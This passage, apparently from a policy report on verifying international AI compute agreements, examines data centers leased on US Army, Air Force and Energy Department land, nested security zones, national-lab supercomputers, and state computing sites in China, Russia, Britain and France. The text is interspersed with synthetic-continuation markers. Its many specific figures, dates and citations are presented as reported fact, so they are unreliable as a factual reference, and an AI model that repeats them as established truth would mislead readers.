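A base that needed 50 megawatts would use 16,800 megawatt-hours in fourteen days. Storing that much energy in batteries would be extremely expensive, so developers will more likely propose generators with fuel on hand or a dependable gas supply, perhaps with batteries to cover the first minutes. The Army says it will also consider fuel cells, hydrogen, advanced reactors, and solar power backed by generators that can run on demand.

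A two-week supply would still not meet the Pentagon's latest standard. Cook reports that new rules will require most US bases to be able to operate for at least three months without outside supplies. The Army will need more fuel, or other sources of power, for the remaining weeks.

The 14-day rule also means the company's power plant must be able to supply the base as well as the data center, so an outsider who measured the plant's output could not assume that all of it went to chips.

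The Army ranked the kinds of data center it wants, according to J News Network. Its first choice is hardened, physically isolated campuses that can process Top Secret work and meet ICD 705, the American standard for buildings that handle the most sensitive intelligence. Its second choice is a large commercial data center for AI and similar heavy computing, with a power usage effectiveness of 1.15 or less. This means cooling and other overhead should use no more than 15 megawatts for every 100 that reach the computers.

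The Army's order of preference would make verification harder. A campus of the kind it prefers would be a classified enclave from the day it opened, even though a private company owned it. An ordinary commercial data center on the same base might have few secrets beyond its customers' data. Both would come from the same solicitation and use the same kind of lease, so a verifier could not tell from the list of leases alone how accessible a campus was.

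The Army is running site tours from November 30 to December 17 and will stop taking questions on January 6. Proposals are due on January 18, 2027. In its first data center round, the Army chose developers about a month after the deadline, but its power plant round took longer. ExecutiveGov reported a June 29 deadline for proposals at seven bases, and Patel (2026), in *Army Selects Three Developers for Commercial Power Projects at Six Installations*, reported the choices on September 23. If the current round takes about as long as those two did, the Army would name developers for some of the nine bases between February and April 2027.

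### The Air Force offers

The Air Force began earlier than the Army but has made less progress. On October 15, 2025, it offered land for up to 50 years at five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Robins in Georgia and McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. Almost 14 months later, the Air Force appears not to have announced a developer for any of them.

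The Air Force's lease terms are more commercial than the Army's. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* says that the data centers would mainly serve commercial customers and that the service neither requires nor guarantees any use of its own. An Air Force unit that wanted computing from one would negotiate a separate contract outside the lease. An inspector would therefore be more likely to find a building with no military work in it than at an Army site, though the separate contract might not be public.

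The Air Force accepts projects that start small if they can reach 100 megawatts in a reasonable time. According to the *Commercial Data Center RFI*, it had earlier asked companies about a much bigger project at Davis-Monthan, with up to 620 acres south of the flight line and 500 megawatts or more. Five hundred megawatts would run about 385,000 H100s. If a developer builds a dedicated power source, the Air Force wants first right of refusal on the electricity during a grid outage. This is weaker than the Army's demand because it only gives the base a chance to buy power and sets no 14-day minimum.

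The most useful detail for a verifier is that the Air Force says it will try to move the base perimeter so that workers can reach the data center without going through base security. If the location makes this impossible, workers will have to meet the base's usual security requirements. At Edwards, where the Air Force tests new aircraft, an inspector could visit much more easily by driving in from a public road than by getting the commander's permission to cross the base. Moving the fence would not remove every objection, because the inspector might still see or photograph secret aircraft from the parking lot.

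The Alaska plans are at an earlier stage. On February 17, 2026, the Department of the Air Force asked companies whether they would want land at Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson Air Force Base or Clear Space Force Station, according to the department's *DAF exploring lease opportunities for data centers in Alaska*. Clear is probably the most sensitive of the three because its radars detect incoming missiles.

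### Water, consent and the risk of attack

The services have answered the objection about water in more detail than any other. Pentagon procurement documents rate the water risk around El Paso as extremely high, according to 李. Army official John Oliver said the Army was encouraging Carlyle to look into new wells for El Paso's desalination plant, which could offset the data center's water use and perhaps leave the city with more water than before. The idea is reasonable because the plant treats salty groundwater that people could not otherwise drink, but studying possible wells does not guarantee that they will supply water.

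In November the Army extended the requirement to projects at the nine bases, which must put back or save at least as much water as they use. They should also use sources such as recycled industrial water rather than aquifers. The Air Force is less strict. It requires applicants to have a plan to protect water and power supplies for the base and its neighbors, and has expressed "heightened interest" in efficient cooling.

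Local consent is harder to obtain. An August 2026 poll by the University of Pennsylvania found that about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area, according to Cook. Nieberg (2026), in *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*, found that one parcel on offer at Fort Hood is within half a mile of residential and commercial property, and several at Fort Bragg are within half a mile of civilian housing. One person interviewed by Spotlight PA (2026) said that residents dislike data centers anyway and resent having the choice taken away.

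The Army requires applicants to describe how they will consult residents and gauge opposition. Officials have promised to discuss power, water and jobs directly with residents, according to *Our data centers are not going to be just big buildings*. The Air Force also asks for projects that suit the surrounding community. But neither service has offered neighbors a veto comparable to the one town councils often have over rezoning private land.

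The economist Jason Walter told DefenseScoop that building on federal land could complicate local taxes and increase demand for infrastructure, and that payment in kind might make this worse. Computing time given to the Army does not help a town pay for road repairs. A developer could still make separate payments to the town, as SB Energy has promised to do around Portsmouth.

The last objection is that a data center could make a base a more attractive target. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit three Amazon cloud data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to Nieberg. DefenseScoop called this probably the first publicly confirmed case of a large American-run commercial data center being hit in combat. Fort Hood is much farther than Bahrain from Iran, and an enemy able to strike it would already have military reasons to do so. Still, computers running weapons software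 would add another reason, and commercial customers in the same building would share the risk.

The military services have said little about this in public. The Army comes closest to addressing it by requiring a security plan and preferring hardened, isolated campuses. Such protection could make inspection harder, because a host that feared an attack would want to keep the layout of its power lines and cooling equipment secret, and an inspector would need much of the same information to estimate how many chips were inside.

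## Security zones and classified computing on a shared site

Most host sites have several nested security zones, and different officials control entry to each. A company at the edge of a site might be free to show a foreign inspector around its building, but only the president could authorize sharing nuclear weapons data held at the center with that inspector's government.

### From the public road to the classified enclave

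Anyone can use the public road outside a host site, but photographing the site from there is sometimes illegal. Federal law makes it a crime to photograph military installations that the president has designated as vital, unless the commander gives permission.

On the *leased parcel*, the tenant decides who enters, within the terms of its lease. American export rules treat showing a foreign visitor controlled technical information as an export to the visitor's country, even when it happens inside the United States. The Commerce Department can license such disclosures. A foreign inspector who counted closed server cabinets would probably not need a license, but one who studied the design of the newest chips might.

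The outer fence of an Energy Department site marks the *controlled site*, where employees, contractors and approved visitors need a badge. The department's Order 142.3B covers unclassified visits by foreign nationals. Staff check each visitor's identity and immigration status and review what the visitor would see. Visitors from "sensitive" countries, including China and Russia, also go through counterintelligence checks. Site managers can approve most visits, but visitors from countries the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism need approval from the energy secretary or a senior delegate.

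The weapons laboratories have stricter access rules. Since April 2025, federal law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the nonpublic areas of Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. The ban also covers weapons production plants, which may include part of Savannah River. A Chinese inspector would therefore need a waiver even to visit Livermore's unclassified supercomputer.

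A site could let foreign scientists run programs on a computer remotely without allowing them into the room that houses it. An undated bulletin from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes a plan to split its open computers into a Collaboration Zone and a more tightly controlled Restricted Zone, and to let people from sensitive countries use the open facility remotely.

In the *guarded security area*, people work with classified documents or equipment, and entry normally requires a security clearance. The Energy Department's main clearances are L and the higher Q. According to a job advertisement from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a Q clearance requires a federal background investigation and US citizenship, and people with either clearance are subject to random drug tests. Security staff can admit uncleared visitors under escort, usually after covering or locking away anything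 classified.

To enter the *classified enclave*, each user needs a clearance and a work-related reason to see the particular information, which officials call a need to know. A 1995 executive order lets agencies give foreign nationals with special expertise limited access, but only to information that the government would release to their country, so it would presumably exclude Chinese inspectors.

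An enclave can also extend far beyond one building. Lawrence Livermore is the main data center for a classified computing hub that serves the whole nuclear weapons complex (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). Someone at another weapons site could presumably start a job on chips in California, and an inspector beside those chips would not know who had started it.

Some information does cross the boundary between classified and unclassified networks. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS)* is an application form for staff who need to move files between the two. A similar service could pass a censored chip log to inspectors if both sides agreed on what to remove.

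### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines its own category of secrets, called *Restricted Data*. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material such as enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy. This information is secret from the moment someone creates it, without an official having to classify it, and stays secret until the government removes it from the category.

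This could affect an inspection of El Capitan, because weapons simulations use Restricted Data and a detailed log of them might contain some. It could also matter at Portsmouth, where Centrus's centrifuges and parts of the old enrichment equipment involve secret technology.

The energy secretary cannot simply waive these rules for a foreign visitor, because sharing Restricted Data with another government requires the president's authorization and a formal agreement. Most of the act's provisions for such sharing are meant for allies, but Congress added one in the 1990s that allows sharing to help verify a treaty. The president must conclude that the sharing would not create an unreasonable risk. Congress wrote the provision with nuclear warheads in mind, and it is unclear whether it would cover an agreement on AI.

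An agreement could avoid much of this problem by requiring disclosure only of facts that are not secret. The number of chips in El Capitan, for example, is already public.

### A closed plant and an active base

At Portsmouth, the data center will be in the outer zones, and most of the secrets are farther in. An inspector would mainly need permission from SB Energy and OpenAI to visit the buildings on private land. The Energy Department would have more say over buildings on its own land, but even there the inspector would have no reason to go near the centrifuges.

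The workforce will also make secrecy difficult. The Department of Energy's *Powering America’s AI Future* predicts 10,000 construction jobs and more than 2,000 permanent ones at Portsmouth. Few of these workers will need clearances unless someone adds a classified enclave later.

Before an inspector can enter an active base such as Dugway, Pentagon rules require guards to confirm the inspector's identity and purpose and to check for criminal or terrorist links. The commander can refuse entry. A foreign official normally applies to visit through an embassy, and the Army decides whether to approve the visit.

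If the data center had a locked hall for Army work, an inspector could enter only with permission from whichever agency owned the information inside. If the inspector needed to see military secrets, an interagency committee on disclosure to foreign governments might have to approve an exception.

A full inspection at Dugway could require agreement from the Army, the base commander, CyrusOne, its customers and an intelligence agency. Any of them could delay a short-notice inspection, and a few days might be long enough for someone to hide what the chips had been doing. The Air Force's plan to move base fences would let inspectors reach the building without passing through the base gate, but they would still need permission to enter a locked hall.

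### How a Japanese investor gets in

The DOE Office of Environmental Management's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) describes a video in which Masayoshi Son, the chairman of SB Energy's parent SoftBank, appears. It may seem odd that a Japanese group can develop a campus at a nuclear site when a foreign inspector might not be allowed to enter.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign takeovers of American companies and some land deals near sensitive sites. It can negotiate conditions or ask the president to block a deal. When SoftBank bought the phone company Sprint in 2013, it accepted a government-approved board member and gave officials a say over network equipment.

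It is unclear whether the committee reviewed the Ohio project. The committee has less power over a foreign-owned company that builds something new than over one that buys an existing business. If SB Energy wanted to do classified work, it would face a further review of its foreign ownership, and the government could require cleared American citizens to run that work without SoftBank's involvement.

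An investor such as SoftBank can accept such limits because it can collect rent without knowing what OpenAI runs on the chips. An inspector would need the information that the limits protect, such as chip counts and logs. The government also has more control over a company, which it can fine or sue, than over a foreign inspector, who could go home with the information.

Nationality also matters, since Japan is an American ally. Inspectors from third countries could avoid the weapons laboratories' ban on Chinese citizens, but they would still have no right to enter a classified enclave.

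### The laboratories' own machines

The national laboratories already run their own AI chips, and several of their machines belong to the Genesis Mission. The mission is an Energy Department effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). It links the department's supercomputers, experiments and data across laboratories (Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, *Genesis Mission*).

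The table lists the most relevant machines with published chip counts. El Capitan's power figure comes from a benchmark test, and the others are estimates based on the type and number of chips. The times use the same assumptions as before.

| Machine | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Power | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Livermore | About 45,000 | 45,000 | 29 MW | 6 days | Running, classified |
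| Venado, Los Alamos | 2,560 | 2,560 | 3 MW | 4 months | Running, classified |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 | 10,000 | 7 MW | 1 month | Running, unclassified |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 | 23,000 | 18 MW | 13 days | Due in 2026; opening not announced |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 | 230,000 | 180 MW | 30 hours | Planned |

El Capitan was the world's second-fastest supercomputer in June 2026, after China's LineShine, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The ranking lists 11,340,000 cores for El Capitan, which is 45,000 AMD chips at 252 cores each by TOP500's count.

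The power figure comes from an earlier test, in which El Capitan performed 1.742 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 60.3 billion per watt, according to GIXtools' *El Capitan retains No. 1 supercomputer ranking*. Dividing the total speed by the speed per watt gives 29 megawatts. An analyst who knew only the power and used the rule of 1.3 kilowatts per H100 would estimate about 22,000 chips, half the real number. El Capitan's chips combine the main processor and the AI processor in one package and use less power than the rule assumes.

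Rankings like this can also mislead because they measure the high-precision arithmetic that physics simulations need. AI training uses lower precision, at which modern chips are much faster. Lux ranked 14th in November 2026, with 0.22 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second), but the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility rates it at 20 exaflops for AI training.

Lux went live in November, as Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Half of its time is for the Genesis Mission. AMD, which helped fund the machine, and other public or private partners can pay to use the other half. The minimum purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months. Each node has eight AI chips, so the minimum comes to about 3.5 million H100-hours, or about half of what a 10²⁵ FLOP training run needs. Two such purchases would be enough for the whole run, and an inspector would need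 the customers' logs as well as the laboratory's.

Argonne's plans are less settled. The Argonne facility's undated page describes Equinox and Solstice as in early development, although gentic.news reported in May 2026 that Equinox was being set up. Lockwood found it unclear who is paying for Solstice and where it will be installed. If it goes into a commercial data center away from the laboratory, Argonne's security zones might not apply to it.

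Two more machines, Mission and Vision, are due at Los Alamos in 2027 and 2028, according to the NNSA (2026), which did not give their chip counts. Los Alamos National Laboratory says Mission will run "exclusively in the classified space". Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects its next large system, Discovery, in 2028 (*ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers*).

All of this computing is small compared with the leased campuses. The five machines in the table would together have about 310,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than the 363,000 H100s that one of the 17 buildings planned in Ohio could power. Their combined power is about 240 megawatts, a quarter of what Amentum proposes at Savannah River.

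An agreement that covered only the very largest clusters could therefore leave out the laboratories' current machines without missing much computing power. An agreement that capped training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP would need to include them, because El Capitan alone might exceed the cap in a week.

### Moving from an open to a classified network

El Capitan and Venado started on open networks, where the manufacturers' engineers can fix faults in a new machine without clearances and outside scientists can test it on unclassified problems. Once the machine works, the laboratory connects it to a classified network. Livermore did the same with an older supercomputer, as *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work* records.

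In its early months, El Capitan was still open enough for ServeTheHome to publish labeled photographs of its processors, network cards and cooling plates. In December 2024, Livermore officials told reporters that the system would join the classified network in mid-March (Salem, 2024, *Wrap up*).

The slide deck *El Capitan Systems* (England, Tomaschke and Futral, 2025) gives March 17, 2025, as the start date for the move. One of the main storage systems would restart empty, so users had to save anything they needed. A small group of users would check that the machine still worked, and programmers from the three weapons laboratories would adapt and test their software. Production work would begin in September. Livermore appears to have carried out the plan, since its 2026 annual report describes El Capitan modeling weapons in fine detail.

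Venado opened in April 2024 and spent its first year on research in areas such as materials science, disease treatment and power grid reliability. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August 2025 that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3 model. Its new work includes studying how plutonium ages.

Los Alamos National Laboratory had always intended to move Venado, but did so quickly "because of the incredible pace of innovation in AI", according to the laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). A verifier could not assume that a laboratory would keep to its original timetable.

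A machine on a classified network can still have many users. The Albuquerque Journal reported that OpenAI expected up to 15,000 laboratory scientists to have access to its models on Venado. But those users cannot freely discuss their work with outsiders, and the open publications that once showed how Venado was used are no longer a reliable guide.

The move need not change anything an outsider can see. The building, chips and cooling equipment can stay the same, power use may be similar, and the laboratory may continue to publish speed tests. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) gave a new, slightly higher score for El Capitan eight months after the planned move, though it did not give the date of the test. Outsiders therefore still have a good idea of how much computing El Capitan can do, but they cannot check whether it spent a particular week on weapons simulations or on training an AI model.

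The best time to count the chips would be before the move, when inspectors could record serial numbers and perhaps attach seals. Afterwards, they might not even be able to take a part away for examination, because laboratories usually destroy storage devices that have held classified data.

Vision may offer such a chance. NVIDIA describes it as a machine for basic science, where researchers can test methods before "higher-consequence work". Los Alamos has not announced plans to move it to a classified network. If Vision followed the same path as Venado, inspectors would have about a year to count its chips.

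## State nuclear and military computing sites outside the United States

No other country appears to have offered nuclear and military land to data center companies on a scale close to that of the United States. Britain comes closest, with a fusion research campus and a closed nuclear power station. In China, Russia and France, the state owns most of the computers at such sites, and outsiders learn about them from purchase records, export blacklists, computer speed rankings and occasional announcements.

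In the table, a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second at the high precision used in the speed rankings, not the lower precision used for AI training.

| Site | Operator | Published size | Status in late 2026 | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mianyang, China | China Academy of Engineering Physics | No reliable total | Active | Research papers, procurement records |
| Changsha, China | National University of Defense Technology | No reliable total | Active | US export notices, published machine designs |
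| LineShine, China | A national supercomputing center | 40,960 processors | Running | Speed rankings, technical reports |
| Kalinin, Russia | Rosatom | 80 MW substation | Running | Company announcements |
| Sarov, Russia | Nuclear weapons institute | About 1 petaflop in 2011 | Active | Old announcements, news reports |
| Culham, Britain | UK Atomic Energy Authority | 1.4 MW, with 100 MW or more on offer | First machine due October 2026 | Tenders, press releases |
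| Aldermaston, Britain | Atomic Weapons Establishment | 7 petaflops (an older machine) | Active | Trade press |
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | Atomic energy commission (CEA) | 35 petaflops | Running since 2021 | The operator's website |
| Asgard, near Paris | Defense ministry | No firm figure | Opened in 2025 | Ministry announcements |

### China

The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear warheads, has been on an American export blacklist since 1997 but kept using American chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nuclear Lab Uses Intel, Nvidia Chips Despite Ban*, the Wall Street Journal found that the academy's own research papers described computers with Intel Xeon processors and Nvidia GeForce graphics cards. This shows that export controls had not given Washington a complete record of what the academy owned, but a few GeForce cards, which are sold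 to consumers for video games, are not evidence of a large AI cluster.

The Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology designed the Tianhe series of supercomputers. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department added the university and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that exporters need a license to supply with controlled goods. The department said it believed two Tianhe machines were being used for "nuclear explosive activities". The university then designed its own chips to upgrade one of them, because Intel could no longer supply the parts.

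In April 2021, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added four more national centers, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, to its Entity List, along with three chip design organizations. It set a "presumption of denial", meaning that license applicants should expect a refusal, according to BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021).

These seven centers are not military bases. The Guangzhou center, for example, is at Sun Yat-sen University, and the centers also serve scientists and companies. A listing is therefore evidence that American officials think weapons designers use a center's computers, but it is little evidence of who controls the building. An inspector might need permission from a university or a city government, and then separate permission from the army to see any military work in the logs.

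The centers matter for AI because their machines can train language models if engineers design the hardware and software together. *China uses supercomputer for AI training amid US curbs on Nvidia chips* (Ma and Yang, 2024) attributes this claim to Zheng Weimin, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

LineShine was the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2026. It has 40,960 general-purpose processors and reached 1.54 exaflops in AI training, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer*. At that speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about two and a half months, compared with about six days on El Capitan. LineShine is faster than El Capitan at the arithmetic used in physics simulations, but its AI training speed is roughly equal to that of 3,900 H100s.

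That is still close to the 5,000 H100s that would worry a verifier. Many people would not call LineShine's processors AI chips, and an agreement that counted only specialized AI chips would leave LineShine out.

LineShine's appearance in the rankings was also a change, because Chinese centers had largely stopped submitting their fastest machines after the 2021 listings. Outsiders had to work out what those machines could do from scientific papers. American export controls, which may have kept some chips out of China, also gave Chinese operators a reason to publish less.

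Evidence about computers on Chinese military land is much thinner. The main public source is procurement records, which show who buys equipment better than they show where it ends up. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia names as partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organizations blacklisted for military ties. The buyers included a unit of the People's Liberation Army and five of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities close to the defense industry. Some tenders specified Nvidia chips, but the records did not show that every deal included them.

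More recent purchases can be small. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) gives examples from Chinese government documents dated July 2025 to January 2026. In one, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a civilian government institute, contracted to buy four Nvidia A100s, which together do about as much AI arithmetic as one H100. Another contract, for a hospital AI platform at Peking University, included export-controlled equipment for connecting chips at high speed.

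None of these purchases points to a large AI cluster on Chinese military land in 2025 or 2026. But an army can keep its most sensitive purchases out of public tenders, so the tenders are poor evidence of whether such a cluster exists, and a verifier should treat the question as open.

If the army only rents time on a commercial cluster, the cluster stands on a company's land, most of its customers are probably civilians, and an inspector could count its chips without entering a base. The logs would be harder to inspect, as they would be at Fort Bliss if the US Army shared chips with Carlyle's customers.

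Many of the Chinese army's AI suppliers fall between these two cases. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* reports that 11 of the top 15 recipients of AI-related military contracts were state-owned companies or research institutes with defense ties. Such an organization could keep a cluster on its own guarded premises, which are neither a base nor an ordinary data center. A treaty would have to specify whether inspectors could enter them.

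### Russia

Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, was early to put data centers beside nuclear power stations. It opened one near the Kalinin plant, northwest of Moscow, in 2018, according to Rosatom's *Digital Era of Nuclear Energy*. In 2020 the first customers connected their own equipment, housed in containers. An 80-megawatt substation supplies the data center, and two cable lines run from the substation directly to the power station's distribution equipment, according to Rosatom's *First customers connect their computing equipment to Rosenergoatom's data centre containers* (2020).

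At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, Kalinin's 80 megawatts would run about 62,000 H100s. But the site may have far fewer AI chips, or none, because one of its first customers, Intelion, is best known for hosting Bitcoin mining machines, whose chips do only one kind of calculation and cannot train an AI model. Rosatom has not published a count of the AI chips there.

In 2020 the company planned five such sites beside its nuclear plants. Price and reliability attract tenants. According to an article published by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, the Kalinin data center has below-market electricity and 100 percent uptime. The article recommends floating or small land-based reactors for data centers in remote places.

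Rosatom is also working with MEPhI, a nuclear university in Moscow, on very small reactors of 5 to 50 megawatts for data centers, as Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reported in June. Each would power roughly 3,800 to 38,000 H100s. The reactors are still being designed, but if Rosatom builds them, a large AI cluster could run at a site with no connection to the public grid.

Much less is public about Sarov, the closed city where Russia designs nuclear weapons. Its weapons institute announced a supercomputer of about one petaflop in 2011, a speed that a few dozen H100s would now match at the same precision. In 2018, the institute confirmed that engineers had tried to use its computers to mine cryptocurrency. Neither report helps estimate Sarov's computing capacity in 2026.

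In February 2025 a Russian news site reported in *Росатом запускает мощный центр обработки данных в Нижегородской области* that Rosatom was launching a powerful data center in the Nizhny Novgorod region. The region includes the closed city of Sarov but is nearly as big as the Czech Republic, so the location given does not establish that the data center is in Sarov.

### Britain

Culham, in Oxfordshire, is home to the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), which researches fusion power and does not work on warheads. Culham is also Britain's first AI Growth Zone, an area where the government wants data centers built faster.

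The site has a large electricity supply left over from the Joint European Torus, an experimental fusion reactor that closed in 2023. UKAEA's notice to industry, *Partnership opportunity for a Mission led AI & Simulation Supercomputing Centre* (2024), gives the supply as 575 megawatts at peak and 144 megawatts steadily. The reactor drew power in short bursts, but a data center needs it all day, so the steady figure limits how many chips the site could run. An estimate based on the peak figure would be about four times too high.

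The authority owns the campus, which covers about 190 acres. In August 2025 it sought a long-term investor to develop at least 10 acres, initially with about 100 megawatts, enough for 77,000 H100s. It was also considering a larger project of up to 500 megawatts. Under UKAEA's *Invitation to Express Interest*, researchers would be able to use up to 20 megawatts of the data center, or equivalent services. That share could power about 15,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in under three weeks. By early December 2026 the authority did not appear to have named an investor.

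The government's own machine at Culham, a £45 million fusion research supercomputer called Sunrise, is far smaller. It draws 1.4 megawatts, enough to run about 1,100 H100s. The energy department is paying for it and first aimed to have it working in June 2026, according to the UK government's *£45M for UK's first AI supercomputer to accelerate fusion energy*. The date later moved to October, according to Culham Campus' *£45 million 'Sunrise' AI supercomputer to power new AI Growth Zone* (2026).

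In September, British and American researchers agreed to explore linking Sunrise to a computer at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, one of the 16 sites on the US Energy Department's 2025 list. They want to train the same AI models on both machines, according to UKAEA's *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026). A treaty that limited the chips at each site would need a rule for models trained jointly at sites in two countries, although it would not be aimed at fusion models and neither government has any reason to hide this work.

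Trawsfynydd in Wales is more like Portsmouth because it is a closed nuclear power station. It is in another AI Growth Zone, and the local council, Cyngor Gwynedd, supports a £20 million business and skills center there as the first phase of a wider plan. Business Wales' *Snowdonia Enterprise Zone* recommends the site to data center operators because it already has trained security staff, restricted airspace and natural cooling. No operator appears to have taken up the offer yet. The airspace rules would keep away small aircraft and drones but would not affect satellites.

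Britain does not seem to have offered military bases to data center developers. In *Military Bases*, a parliamentary answer from November 2025, the defense minister Luke Pollard said that his ministry was reviewing its land and that some might suit start-ups, but he did not mention data centers (Pollard 2025). Two months later, in another parliamentary answer, he said that surplus military land had room for at least 100,000 homes. Housing may compete more strongly for military land in crowded Britain than in the Utah desert.

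The British armed forces want more computing of their own. *The Defence Investment Plan*, published by the Ministry of Defence in mid-2026, calls computing "a critical limiting factor" and budgets about £3.6 billion over four years for AI and autonomy. It also promises a first version of a cloud network for secret work by the end of the year. The Ministry of Defence (2026) told Parliament in July that a separate £5.5 billion for digital infrastructure covers data centers, among other things. A foreign analyst can learn from these budgets that the ministry is buying computers, but not how many chips there are or which bases house them.

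The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's warheads, has disclosed at least some of its computers. Several years ago it chose a seven-petaflop supercomputer called Vulcan, with ordinary AMD processors, according to Data Center Dynamics' *UK's Atomic Weapons Establishment deploy Shasta supercomputer*. That choice is little evidence of what AI chips the establishment may have now.

### France

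France keeps its weapons computers and some of its most important scientific computers in the same town, Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. The CEA runs a machine there called EXA1 for nuclear weapons work. It reaches 35 petaflops, according to CEA's *Defence computing facilities*. Since late 2022, defense companies have been able to run their own calculations at a second, secure center in the town.

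The CEA's open computing center in the same town is due to receive a much faster machine, Alice Recoque, in 2026. French and other European researchers will be able to use it in 2027. The CEA has published that the machine will contain AMD's MI430X AI chips and how much memory each chip will have. As at Livermore, inspectors could presumably visit the open machine without going near the secret one.

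Of the French machines, Asgard would interest a verifier most because the armed forces bought it specifically for AI. In October 2024 the Ministère des Armées (2024) announced that it was acquiring the largest classified AI computing capacity in Europe. The machine opened the following year inside a hardened military site near Paris, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard*. It was designed as a classified enclave for training and running models that may not leave a secure environment. The claim that it is the largest in Europe does not specify how many chips it has.

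In June 2026 France declared defense AI an "essential security interest", according to the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The wording resembles a clause in European Union law that lets a member state withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its essential security interests. French officials may have had procurement in mind, but they could use the same argument to ask for a *national security exclusion*, a treaty clause that exempts certain places or activities from inspection. Asgard would be an obvious candidate for such an exclusion.

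The French government advises developers and local officials on commercial data centers through its *Guide Implantation de centres de données* (2025). The state-owned power company EDF has also offered developers some of its industrial land. There is no clear sign that France has offered military bases or CEA land as the United States has offered its own.

### What each state publishes

States publish most about computers when they need customers, investors or planning permission. Rosatom advertises Kalinin because it sells space there, while the Sarov institute has nothing to sell to the public. UKAEA published grid voltages and plot sizes to attract bidders, while the British defense ministry publishes only budgets. Even in the United States, the Department of the Air Force answers public questions about who will pay for and own the data centers on its bases, but El Capitan's workload is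 secret.

The United States still publishes far more about its host sites than any other country, because it has invited so many private companies onto them. Public sources give the number of buildings planned in Ohio, the megawatts of computing equipment in them, the tenant and the chip supplier. For the academy in Mianyang, only some research papers and purchase records are available, and they are several years out of date. Britain and France fall in between, describing their open machines well and naming some secret ones.

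This imbalance would make a Chinese declaration harder to verify than an American one. If the United States declared too few chips in Ohio, the company's securities filings, local reporters or a court case might expose the undercount. Almost no public source could contradict a Chinese declaration of 2,000 AI chips at Mianyang, so verifying it would depend on intelligence or inspection.

### Would equal inspections be fair?

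If an agreement let the United States and China each visit the other's host sites five times a year, American critics could reasonably object that their side would reveal more than it learned. Chinese inspectors in Ohio might see the newest Nvidia equipment, which their own companies cannot legally buy, and how engineers cool and connect it. American inspectors would probably see less advanced machines, at sites that Chinese officials had chosen to declare. If China also had an undeclared cluster, visits to the declared sites would not find it.

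But an open state has less left to reveal, because more about it is already public. The main risk in Ohio is to technical secrets, and inspectors who only counted closed cabinets would learn few of them.

Chinese officials could argue that they have more to lose from foreign inspections. A first visit to a secret site would reveal more than another visit to a publicized one, including the location of power lines and cooling equipment, which would help anyone planning to bomb it. A visit might also show that the government has less computing power than its rivals believe, which it may prefer to hide. The Soviet Union similarly worried during the 1963 test-ban talks that inspectors would spy.

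Export controls give China an additional reason, which the Soviet Union did not have, to resist inspections, because a thorough chip count could expose its suppliers. If inspectors found restricted Nvidia chips at a blacklisted institute, American investigators could use the serial numbers to trace the seller, which the Commerce Department could then blacklist.

Both arguments are sound, and both come from the fact that China has published less. The United States has good reason to refuse a treaty based on declarations alone, but there is also good reason to expect China to ask for a lot in return for accepting anything more. Equal numbers of visits would not settle either argument. It would help more if both sides first had to declare the same facts about every host site, such as its location, power supply and number of chips, so that inspectors started with similar information about each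 country.

The United States could also promise not to use serial numbers from inspections to punish suppliers. Congress would probably object to forgiving sales that American law forbids, and China would have little reason to trust the promise unless the agreement included it.

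## Power supply and the separation of loads

If a state declares both a site's power supply and its number of AI chips, inspectors can check one figure against the other, assuming 1.3 kilowatts per H100. But a host site also powers pumps, offices and laboratories, and sometimes reactors or centrifuges. Electricity that inspectors cannot trace to these loads or to the declared chips could be running undeclared chips.

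### Existing loads

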